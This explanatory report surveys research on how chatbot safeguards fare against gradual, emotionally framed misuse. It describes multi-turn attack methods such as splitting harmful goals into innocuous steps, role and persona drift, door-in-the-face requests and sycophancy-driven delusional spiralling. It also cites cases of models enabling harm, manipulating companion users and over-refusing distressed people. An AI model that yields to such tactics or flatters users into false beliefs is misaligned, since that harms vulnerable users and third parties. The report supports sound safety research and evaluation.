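# How well AI chatbot safeguards hold up against gradual, emotionally framed misuse in long conversations

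## What is gradual, emotionally framed misuse, and what is meant to stop it?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to what a person types. The companies train these models to decline dangerous requests and add further checks around them. Much of that protection, and most of the testing of it, focuses on single messages, where someone asks for something harmful and the chatbot either helps or does not. Gradual, emotionally framed misuse does not fit this approach because the harm builds up over a conversation and the requests are expressed in terms of distress, affection, grief, guilt or trust.

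In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his girlfriend left three weeks ago and that he has hardly slept since, and the chatbot replies with sympathy. He asks why someone would block the number of a person they had loved for four years, and gets a gentle answer about needing distance. He mentions that she climbs, and asks which evenings climbing gyms tend to be busy. Then he asks for a short, friendly message in the voice of a woman who has just taken up climbing and would like company. Each message would seem acceptable on its own, but together they show a man working out where his former girlfriend will be and preparing a false identity to reach her after she has cut off contact. His grief may be real, and he may not think he is doing anything harmful.

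Gradual misuse is harmful use spread over many turns, where a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. The model would refuse few or none of the user's messages if it saw each one alone. Emotional framing means presenting a request through distress, affection, grief, guilt or trust, whether sincerely or as a tactic. The two often occur together, and this report covers cases where they do, but either can occur without the other.

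Gradual misuse can work without an emotional appeal. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, took harmful aims from existing test sets, split each into roughly four steps, and had a second language model play the user and work through them. They compared this with putting the whole aim into one request. Over 132 malicious scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave harmful help in none of the single requests and in 14% of the stepwise conversations. The rate rose from under 1% to 42% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and from 10% to 86% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These models are small and, by late 2026, old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of the leading chatbots, but the rate was higher in stepwise conversations for all three.

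Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes how outside testers at Trajectory Labs tried to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known software attacks. The safeguards blocked them when they stated the goal. In ten sessions they made some progress by splitting the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those sessions still produced no working attack, and the other four needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical parts.

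Emotional framing can fit in a single message, such as one that combines a story of panic with a request. *EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on emotion and refusal, cites an earlier experiment in which priming a model with stress made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. *EmoRSS* itself is about the opposite error, in which emotional wording leads a model to refuse something harmless. Since emotion in a message can make a model more likely to comply or to refuse, "be more careful when the user is upset" is a doubtful rule.

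### Three kinds of user

Quite different people end up in such conversations. One kind of user wants help that the model has refused, or would refuse, and uses emotion to get it. If a story about a dying relative fails, this user can open a new conversation and try another story. Research on emotion and model safety has mostly dealt with this kind of user. *EmoRSS* describes the existing studies as focused mainly on emotional cues that make harmful requests succeed.

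Other users are sincere. People have confided in machines for as long as machines have produced conversation, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) defines it as reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify, and adds that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. Sincere disclosure is therefore ordinary, but it becomes a safety problem when a person in real distress starts asking for things that are dangerous to themselves or to others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary or ambiguous alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. A request for help with a farewell letter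 is one example. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, Axios, 2026) reports that when the nonprofit Transluce simulated conversations with users in crisis, most models were too willing to help with such notes even where the distress was apparent.

This person is not an adversary, and simply refusing to answer may be a bad response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes working with crisis-support specialists to add nuance to these replies, so that the model doesn't refuse to engage at all or misread the user's intent.

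Other users target somebody else, and romance fraud is the best-documented form of this. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims of scams in which an operator builds intimacy over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust, which is text work that a language model can do. The researchers also had 22 people chat for a week with both a human operator and a model passing as human. Participants went along with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human's. The experiment was small and no participant lost savings, but it does not suggest that a model would be worse than a human at this work.

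In a romance scam, the user may plainly instruct the chatbot to write something warm to a lonely stranger, so the affection is in the output rather than the request. Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to exploit it, has the same structure. Scammers also use mainstream products. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers OpenAI's banning of accounts linked to romance scammers. Even these users may deserve some sympathy. Most of the 115 low-level scammers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had survived trafficking, and OpenAI's account of one scam network noted that content from some users suggested trafficking or forced labour.

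The distinction depends on people's aims, which aren't always clear from a transcript. The man with the climbing questions could be in real distress or using his distress, and in either case he is preparing to deceive someone else. Anthropic also concedes that users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous" in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### Harm the model starts

In all three cases the harmful aim or dangerous request comes from the user, but some harm in long emotional conversations starts with the model. The usual cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. At its worst, sycophancy leads to what *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) calls delusional spiralling, in which long interactions leave a user highly confident in outlandish beliefs. The Human Line Project,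 which collects such cases, had documented almost 300 when that paper appeared.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, offer a way to draw the line. They studied 35,390 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion app, and sorted the AI's part in harmful exchanges by who took the initiative and how closely the AI was involved. This gave four roles, for which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) supplies short definitions. A perpetrator causes the harm directly, and an instigator encourages the user to cause it. A facilitator provides the means, while an enabler supports harmful behaviour that the user began. Misuse in the sense used here makes the model a facilitator or an enabler. (Harmful AI behaviour turned up in 29.3% of the excerpts, but users had chosen these screenshots to post on Reddit, so the figure is no estimate of how often Replika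 misbehaved.)

The line is harder to draw in real conversations than in theory. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found initial evidence that false beliefs grow in both directions, with the chatbot both reinforcing and mirroring the user's belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from people who reported having been harmed, and found that every user had encountered a chatbot that claimed romantic or strong platonic affinity for them. After some weeks of such exchanges, there may be no useful answer to whether the user or the chatbot started them.

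The same safeguards apply to some conversations that involve no misuse, because the model can fail in a similar way. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who says, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A model that responds with friendly curiosity could reinforce the belief. The user isn't asking for anything the model should refuse, but as with gradual misuse, the model has to stay warm towards the person without going along with where the conversation is heading. Providers train for both problems together and test for them with similar methods.

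Gradual, emotionally framed misuse is distinct from companionship use and emotional reliance. Companionship use is talking to a chatbot for friendship, romance, comfort or emotional support, and it is not misuse. Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships or daily functioning. It can be harmful even if nobody intends harm.

### The layers of protection

OpenAI and Anthropic describe broadly similar stacks of safeguards. Two of the layers are in place before the user types anything.

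Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests or to answer only their safe part. Anthropic does this partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that fit people's stated preferences and the company's own view of how the model should behave. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used "safe completions", in which the model helps as far as it safely can, for instance with a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail. A trained model works from the whole conversation so far, as long as it fits into the text the model can process at once. It normally has no access to the user's other conversations, except through features such as the short "safety summaries" that OpenAI introduced in 2026. In its reply, the model can refuse, ask a question, change the subject or point to a helpline, but it cannot suspend the user. OpenAI also conceded in 2025 that parts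 of this training may degrade as a conversation grows longer, which is one reason the subject gets attention.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator, the company or person running the product, places before the conversation. It contains no information about the particular user unless somebody adds it, but it affects how the model interprets everything that follows. For example, before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic added wording to the prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai, that steers the model away from describing self-harm as an effective way to cope, even when the user insists that it is. A system prompt is quick and easy to change, and it can make a large difference. The model handled 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately without the system prompt and 94% with it. However, a company that builds its own app on the same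 model writes its own prompt and may leave out these instructions.

Classifiers are separate models that label messages, replies or whole conversations as safe or unsafe during the chat. Anthropic runs several at once, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. Developers choose how much of the conversation a classifier reads and what happens when it flags something. OpenAI blocks replies that a classifier marks as contrary to the model's safety training, and has also rerouted sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from responding. Its suicide and self-harm classifier triggers a milder response, a banner with helplines.

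Classifiers are limited to detecting particular categories of harm. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used filters (Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API), and the filters flagged none of them, because friendly, supportive messages are not a category of harm.

Usage monitoring is the provider's review of conversations and accounts, by software or by people, during use or afterwards. It can draw on more context than the other safeguards. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag activity and trained reviewers who then examine the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for each account, to catch conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate. Providers can respond to what they find by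 warning the user or closing the account, and OpenAI can notify the police where it judges that there is an imminent and credible risk to others. However, a reviewer may reach a conversation after the user already has what they wanted. Providers also see less when the user comes through another company's app. Anthropic lets that company decide whether to pass on user IDs, and without them it is harder to trace a violation to one person.

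In theory, the last layer is the main safeguard against someone who spreads a harmful project in small pieces over several conversations, while someone who breaks down during one long night depends mostly on the model for protection.

### How the tests work

A single-turn test gives the model one message with no history and grades the reply. A multi-turn test grades a whole conversation, usually with a simulated user played by another language model. At Anthropic, policy experts specify the user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model writes the messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply fails the whole conversation. Other researchers report the unsafe rate instead, which many papers call the attack success rate. Rates per reply and rates per conversation are easy to confuse, but they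 are not comparable.

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. A false positive is a harmless message, conversation or user that a classifier or reviewer flags as harmful. Both errors matter here because any safeguard can score perfectly on harmful conversations by blocking every sad message. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, addresses this with pairs of dialogues that open with the same two user messages. The third message reveals a harmful purpose in one dialogue and a benign purpose in the other, such as asking about safety equipment for hikers near a cliff. A model fails if it refuses too early in the benign dialogue or never detects the harmful purpose in the other.

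Published scores rarely cover every safeguard. Anthropic ran its September 2026 safeguard evaluations with and without the system prompt, but both runs left out the real-time probes and offline monitoring it uses in production. The scores therefore measure refusal training and the system prompt. In real use, a classifier or a human reviewer might still have checked a conversation that the evaluations counted as a failure.

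## Why would a model refuse a request at once but grant it later?

A language model normally has only the current conversation to work from. If it refuses a request in an opening message and grants the same request later in the same conversation, the difference has to come from the text in between, apart from some randomness in how the model picks words. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that can operate together, and the evidence is much better for some than others.

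The most direct test is to send a model the same final request with and without the earlier conversation. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, did this with 1,500 scripted scenarios, 1,000 on illegal activities and 500 on offensive content. Each scenario had five user messages, the last of which was a harmful request. They gave seven models the full script and then, in a fresh conversation, only the last message. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model complied.

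| Model | Illegal activities: last message alone | Illegal activities: with history | Offensive content: last message alone | Offensive content: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
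| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Conversation history raised compliance with requests about illegal activities by about 32 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the largest effect in the study. Averaged over illegal activities and offensive content, compliance rose by 1 to 21 points across the five GPT models. On offensive content alone, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini complied less often when the history was included. The history barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance.

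These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The scripts were also fixed, and a model that resisted them might still comply with a person who adapts to each reply. The last message included a cover story in both conditions, so the comparison probably understates the difference between a request with no cover story and a full conversation. Still, two of the seven models barely changed, so a conversation does not always weaken a model's refusals.

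### Training that scores single replies

Refusal training often pairs a harmful prompt with one safe reply and one unsafe reply, and makes the model more likely to give the safe one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *TRACE* that two models can have exactly the same training loss (the score that training is designed to minimise) even though one gives an unsafe reply at every step of a long conversation and the other never does. This is possible because the loss covers only the prompts in the training set, and a conversation soon moves beyond them.

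That is a worst case, and the paper also works out when single-prompt training should carry over. It matches dangerous points in a conversation with training prompts that have the same harmful intent. It assumes that training cuts the probability of unsafe text at the training prompt by a factor of at least e^Δ, and that the surrounding dialogue changes that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, both before and after training. Under these assumptions, the guaranteed limit on risk can shrink only if Δ is greater than 2ε. Any risk that training adds at unmatched points reduces that gain and can cancel it. A long, tearful conversation presumably resembles a one-line training prompt less than a blunt request does, so ε is probably larger there, and some dangerous points may have no match.

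Single-prompt training can carry over to long conversations better than it usually has. The *TRACE* training method uses only single prompts but gives different weight to different words within each reply. Across five open models and seven kinds of multi-turn attack, its mean unsafe rate was 29%, compared with 53% for earlier methods. The earlier methods were therefore part of the problem, though 29% is still high. Training on whole conversations is an alternative, but it covers only the strategies that appear in those conversations.

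This account explains why a gap between first and later replies could exist. It doesn't explain which conversations open it.

### Earlier replies as precedent

A model's own replies become part of the text it continues, so giving a partial answer may make a fuller one more likely. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) proposes this as one reason for the results of its tests with a simulated user. As those conversations went on, a safety filter rated more of the user's messages as safe, while the share of safe replies from the model fell. This pattern is consistent with earlier concessions contributing to later unsafe replies. But the filter may have missed harmful aims in indirect wording, and the paper does not treat accumulated context as the only cause.

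A cleaner test changes only the model's replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using ordinary tasks such as coding and maths in which the user revealed the instructions bit by bit. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement, and had the model write the last reply again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by only 0.027 on average. They then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but 64% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the outcome. Some of those improvements would have happened on a rerun with nothing replaced, although a check on one model found gains beyond that. The experiment did not test safety, but if safety behaves like task performance, one bad concession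 could matter more than the number of turns.

Precedent can also make a model less likely to comply. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the final request unchanged, adding a refusal to the conversation history had this effect on older models.

The effect of a refusal varies by model, however. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models in August 2026 with 60 sensitive but not dangerous requests for a harsh opinion about some type of institution. Each model received the request on its own, after refusing a more extreme version, and after answering a harmless question on the same topic. Claude Opus 5 complied 29% of the time when asked directly and 66% of the time after refusing the extreme version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance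 fell from 25% to 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 59% to 43%. Starting with the harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by between 4 and 35 percentage points, so a harmless opening does not by itself make a model more likely to comply.

Jordan interprets these results as the model staying consistent with its own last reply. The model can grant a smaller request without contradicting itself only if that request falls outside what it just refused. This explanation is an inference from behaviour, and the advantage did not extend to requests from public safety tests, which mostly ask for something practical, such as instructions or code. With those requests, no model became significantly more compliant after a refusal, and Opus 5 became less compliant.

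A model seems more likely to grant an objectionable request after complying with a smaller one than after refusing a larger one. Jordan cites a 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which GPT-5 mini failed to refuse an objectionable request 33% of the time. That rate rose to 66% when the model was given a scripted history of complying with a smaller request. In Jordan's own test of the same version of the model, a refused larger request changed the rate by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Together, these results suggest that what matters is whether the model has already conceded something of the same kind.

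### Roles and relationships

A role can also add pressure on the model to be consistent. If it has played a devoted partner or loyal friend for two hours, a refusal may be out of character.

The best evidence on consistency comes from decisions by AI agents, not from chats. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful steps had already taken place, then had them choose between two safe and two unsafe next steps. Under neutral instructions, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe step. When also told to stay consistent with the earlier steps, these four models chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of scenarios. When the earlier steps were safe, 16 of the 17 models given the same instruction chose an unsafe step in 7% of scenarios or fewer. For the four Anthropic and OpenAI models, neither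 the harmful earlier steps nor the instruction to stay consistent was enough alone to produce the high rates of unsafe choices.

The smaller models in the same families changed much less, perhaps because the larger models follow instructions more faithfully. Haiku 4.5 reached 14% and GPT-5.4 nano 7%. Other models chose unsafe steps even without encouragement. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of scenarios under neutral instructions, although that fell to 47% when the options appeared in other orders.

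This result may not carry over to companion chatbots, because the scenarios contained no relationship or emotion and the models had to answer at once, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. A system prompt telling the model to stay in character, or a user reminding it of what it has promised, could still work like the demand for consistency. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found chatbots professing love or friendship in logs from people who reported harm, but those logs can't show whether the same chatbot would have refused a later request if it had stayed distant. Testing that would require giving a model the same final request after an affectionate history and after a detached one, and that comparison seems to be missing.

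### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is another possible explanation. A model that tends to agree with users may accept a claim early on, which can make a later request look reasonable. Suppose a user says her sister is turning the family against her, and the model sympathises without asking how she knows. If she then asks for help reading her sister's messages, the request looks like self-defence.

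*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' long-term well-being, traces this habit to training. If raters reward affirmation, the model learns to treat emotional support and endorsement as the same thing, since both score well over a short exchange. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits with the problem of scoring replies one at a time, since an affirming reply can be the best answer to one message and still be a mistake in the conversation as a whole.

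There is better evidence that agreement grows with context. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) tested models with and without two weeks of real conversations collected from 38 people. The models usually agreed more when they had the context. The largest increases came with a stored profile of the user, which made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to give an overly affirmative answer. Some models also became more agreeable when the context was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so information about the user can't be the whole explanation.

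*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, found that 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply. Some of that is expected, because a conversation has only one first reply and several later ones. Telling the models to be factual in the system prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them colder towards people who deserved support. About half of these new failures were severe.

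In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran a small experiment on how unsupported premises build up. They wrote nine user personas and ran each through a 12-turn conversation under each of three policies, for a total of 27 conversations. The first policy, periodic grounding, repeated a corrective prompt during the conversation. The second gave the model a safety-minded persona once, and the third added no intervention. Two OpenAI models, which were not shown the corrective prompts, then scored from −1 to 4 how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's unsupported belief.

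Periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower than doing nothing (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73, p = 0.0078). With nine matched pairs, the smallest p-value this kind of test can give is about 0.004, so the result is close to the strongest the design allows. But the nine people were invented, and the result can't show how common such conversations are, whether real users would respond the same way, or whether a half-point difference would protect anybody. The judges may also have recognised the policies by their style, since a simple program could identify the policy from the chatbot's text 56% of the time, against 33% by chance.

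The evidence comparing the two interventions is even weaker. The researchers detected no difference between periodic grounding and the one-time persona, but nine personas are too few to conclude that they work equally well. Each conversation also had only one score, so we can't tell when the chatbot began to endorse the belief. The pilot justifies running a larger study with real users before choosing one policy over another.

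### Drift away from the assistant persona

A language model can write in the voice of almost any character, and training makes one character, the helpful assistant, its default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model leaves that default. They had three open models answer questions as 275 characters and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They used the difference between the average activations for the default assistant and for the other characters to define a direction, the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position along this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

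The researchers then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, no matter which of three other models played the user. Messages disclosing emotional vulnerability were among those that led to the replies farthest from the assistant end.

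The model's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just written and much less on where the model had been before. This only partly fits the idea of "drift" as a slow slide in which each step starts from the last one. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. In one conversation, a run of practical questions brought a role-playing model back towards the assistant end, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. The user's latest message also depends on the earlier conversation, since people rarely open with their most vulnerable disclosure.

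In a separate experiment, the researchers used an opening turn to put the model into one of the 275 roles, then asked a harmful question. The further the opening reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role's character also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

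They also tested the link by intervening with a method called activation capping. When the model's activations fall below a set minimum on the assistant-like axis, capping raises them to that minimum, and otherwise it leaves them unchanged. On prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in the two models they report, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour.

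The evidence is weakest on whether emotional conversations lead to harmful answers. One experiment shows that these conversations move the model along the axis, and others link the distance created by explicit role-play to harmful answers. For emotional conversations that end in harm, the paper offers only case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the same messages as signs of serious distress. A few chosen conversations can show that this happens but not how often. All three models tested are also well behind the leading chatbots, and none had the reasoning training that leading chatbots now get.

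### Real ambiguity about intent

In some cases, the model grants a different request from the one it refused, one that leaves out whatever made the first objectionable.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) measured how much such omissions matter, using requests for help with dishonest research. One example is a request to shorten a description of methods in a way that drops an awkward fact, which looks like normal editing. With the misconduct unchanged, stating the facts that the user wanted to hide raised refusals from 49% to 65%, and stating the user's motive raised them from 55% to 63%. Many models still helped with the explicit requests, so ambiguity explains only part of the compliance.

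The form of the request has a larger effect. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models had refused at least some of the time and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them every time. These requests came from the milder part of the test sets, and explaining a topic is often the right response. But someone who asks for one explanation after another can learn a good deal without asking for anything that a model would normally refuse.

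Ambiguity also complicates the fix Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest, which is to recheck the last message without its history. This would help when the history is a false excuse for a plainly harmful request. It wouldn't catch the man who wants a friendly message in a climber's voice, because his last request looks harmless without the rest of the conversation. It would also discard honest context. A nurse who has spent ten minutes describing a patient's medication has given the model a real reason to answer a question about overdose, although the model can't check whether such a story is true.

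### What emotion adds

All of these mechanisms could operate in a calm conversation. It is hard to say whether emotion makes them stronger, because few experiments vary the emotional tone while keeping the request the same, and those few mostly use single messages and small models.

*EmoRSS* took 512 requests from safety tests and put a first-person statement of distress in front of each, leaving the request itself unchanged. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B failed to give a real answer to 5.7% of harmless requests in their neutral form and 22.9% in their distressed form. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 18.2% to 21.4%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at or near zero in both models. In this test, distress made ordinary help harder to get and didn't help anyone obtain harmful content. The test may have missed an effect because it used blatant requests from standard test sets. Emotion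 could matter more for borderline requests, or after the model has already offered sympathy.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, suggest why emotional tone could make a model either more or less likely to refuse. They found internal directions that correspond to how pleasant and how agitated a text is. Pushing three small models along these directions could increase or decrease how often they refused and how often they agreed. The researchers argue that the words of a refusal and the words of compliance differ in emotional tone, so a shift in tone makes one set more likely than the other. Because they altered the models' internals directly, the experiment doesn't establish that a user's messages can have an effect of the same size.

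The model's warmth may matter as well as the user's distress. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer also makes them more sycophantic. The instructions for producing the warmer training replies required every factual detail to stay the same, so changing the tone was apparently enough to cause this effect.

Evidence from longer conversations is harder to interpret. The therapy-like and coding conversations that Lu and colleagues compared differed in subject as well as emotion. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 87.3% across four models for an attacking model trained in multi-turn persuasion, but persuasion involves more than emotion. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of emotion by giving the same model the same sequence of requests,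 once in a flat tone and once in a distressed one.

The closest evidence comes from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which compared matched conversations with users who were only distressed and users who were also delusional. It counted a sympathetic reply as unsafe if the reply also confirmed a delusion or enabled harm. Among open models, 28% to 38% of sympathetic replies were unsafe in the distress-only conversations, compared with 73% to 81% in the delusional ones. Part of that gap probably comes from the definition, since the model can't confirm delusions the user doesn't have. The paper's explanation is that each false premise the model leaves unchallenged adds to a "narrative debt", which makes it harder to intervene later. On that view, sympathy is fairly safe by itself but becomes riskier when the model also accepts the user's account of events.

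## Do safeguards weaken with length, or do long conversations just offer more chances to fail?

Even if precedent, sycophancy and drift had no effect, a model would fail more often in long conversations than in short ones, because it writes more replies and any of them can go wrong. This effect is exposure, as distinct from erosion, in which the safeguards themselves weaken and each later reply is more likely to be unsafe.

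Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. If long conversations weaken a model's safeguards, starting a new chat or repeating the safety instructions partway through should restore them. If they only offer more chances to fail, a new chat won't help, because someone who opens seven new chats gets as many chances as someone who sends seven messages in one chat. Reducing the overall risk then requires making each reply less likely to fail, or monitoring that links a user's attempts.

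Let h be the chance that the next reply is unsafe, given that all the earlier ones were safe. With exposure alone, h stays constant as the conversation goes on, while with erosion it rises. If h is constant, the chance that K replies are all safe is (1−h)^K, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1−(1−h)^K. With h at 1%, that comes to 1% after one reply, about 7% after seven and nearly 40% after fifty.

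In *TRACE*, Li and colleagues prove a looser limit that doesn't require constant risk. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is never more than the sum of the risks at each reply. If each of seven replies has a 10% risk, the limit is 70%. The actual chance depends heavily on whether failures cluster in the same conversations. It is 52% if failures are independent, but 10% if the same tenth of conversations fail every time.

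Constant risk is a baseline for comparison and probably doesn't describe any model realistically. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tracked nine models that had answered a factual question correctly and then faced up to eight messages pressing them to change the answer. The risk of a first wrong answer jumped when the user's wording changed abruptly from one message to the next, and it was lower in conversations that had already drifted far in total. The researchers interpret the second result as adaptation, but conversations prone to failure may have failed before they could drift far.

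### Three ways of counting failures

The same conversations can look very different depending on what a study counts. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 scripts in which someone with a serious illness says they intend to treat themselves and asks about medication. Each script had three user messages, fixed in advance. Eight models each replied to every script, producing 4,000 conversations.

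The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first reply, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. By the third reply, 71.6% of conversations had included at least one unsafe reply, a share that cannot fall as conversations continue. The risk of a first failure differs from both of these shares because it counts only conversations with no earlier unsafe reply. It was 26.4% at the first reply, 53.7% at the second and about 17% at the third, so it roughly doubled and then fell below where it started.

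If each reply carried the same 26.4% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in three replies would be 60%, so the extra chances to fail don't fully explain the 71.6%. But this doesn't show that the models' safeguards had weakened by the second reply, because the second message was also a different request. It might present the question as educational or hypothetical, or ask about somebody else, and the models might have answered it just as readily if it had come first. Sending that message alone would have tested this.

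An unsafe reply didn't always lead to another, either. Of the 2,521 conversations in which the second reply was unsafe, 495 returned to a fully safe answer in the third.

### CompanionEval and the constant-risk prediction

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data on emotional conversations of several lengths. Its test, CompanionEval, has 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. Each setting combines an invented user, a companion character suited to that user, and a scenario aimed at one harmful behaviour. In many of them, the companion itself does the harm, such as by manipulating or controlling the user, so the test covers more than misuse.

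Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to keep pressing if the companion deflected or tried to calm things down. The tested model received only its character description and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 then gave each conversation one label, safe or unsafe. Its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 390 conversations (κ = 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

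The researchers ran every setting at one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. Averaged over ten models, the unsafe rate rose from 9.80% at one turn to 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. In 83.58% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first failure came later than the first reply.

This is good evidence that a one-message test misses most failures. But exposure alone would also produce a rise, and with h at 9.80% the rise would be bigger, reaching about 51% at seven exchanges. The table shows the same comparison for each model, using its one-exchange rate as h.

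| Model | Unsafe at one exchange | Unsafe at seven exchanges | Constant-risk prediction for seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 8.12% | 22.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73% | 9.62% | 23.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72% | 9.86% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00% | 32.21% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 38.98% | 59.2% |
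| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 49.84% | 72.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 51.06% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% | 84.0% |

Nine of the ten models failed less often than a constant risk per exchange would predict. MiniMax-M3 failed slightly more often, but the prediction for it is based on only about 34 failures at one exchange, so chance could easily explain the gap. The rise in failures with conversation length is therefore not evidence that safeguards weaken.

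Part of the shortfall comes from pooling the models, so it doesn't show that they became safer as conversations went on. A few models fail often and others rarely, and applying the formula to their average gives too high a figure. Calculating a prediction for each model and then averaging the predictions gives about 44% instead of 51%. Pooling scenarios presumably inflates each model's prediction too, since some scenarios are much harder than others.

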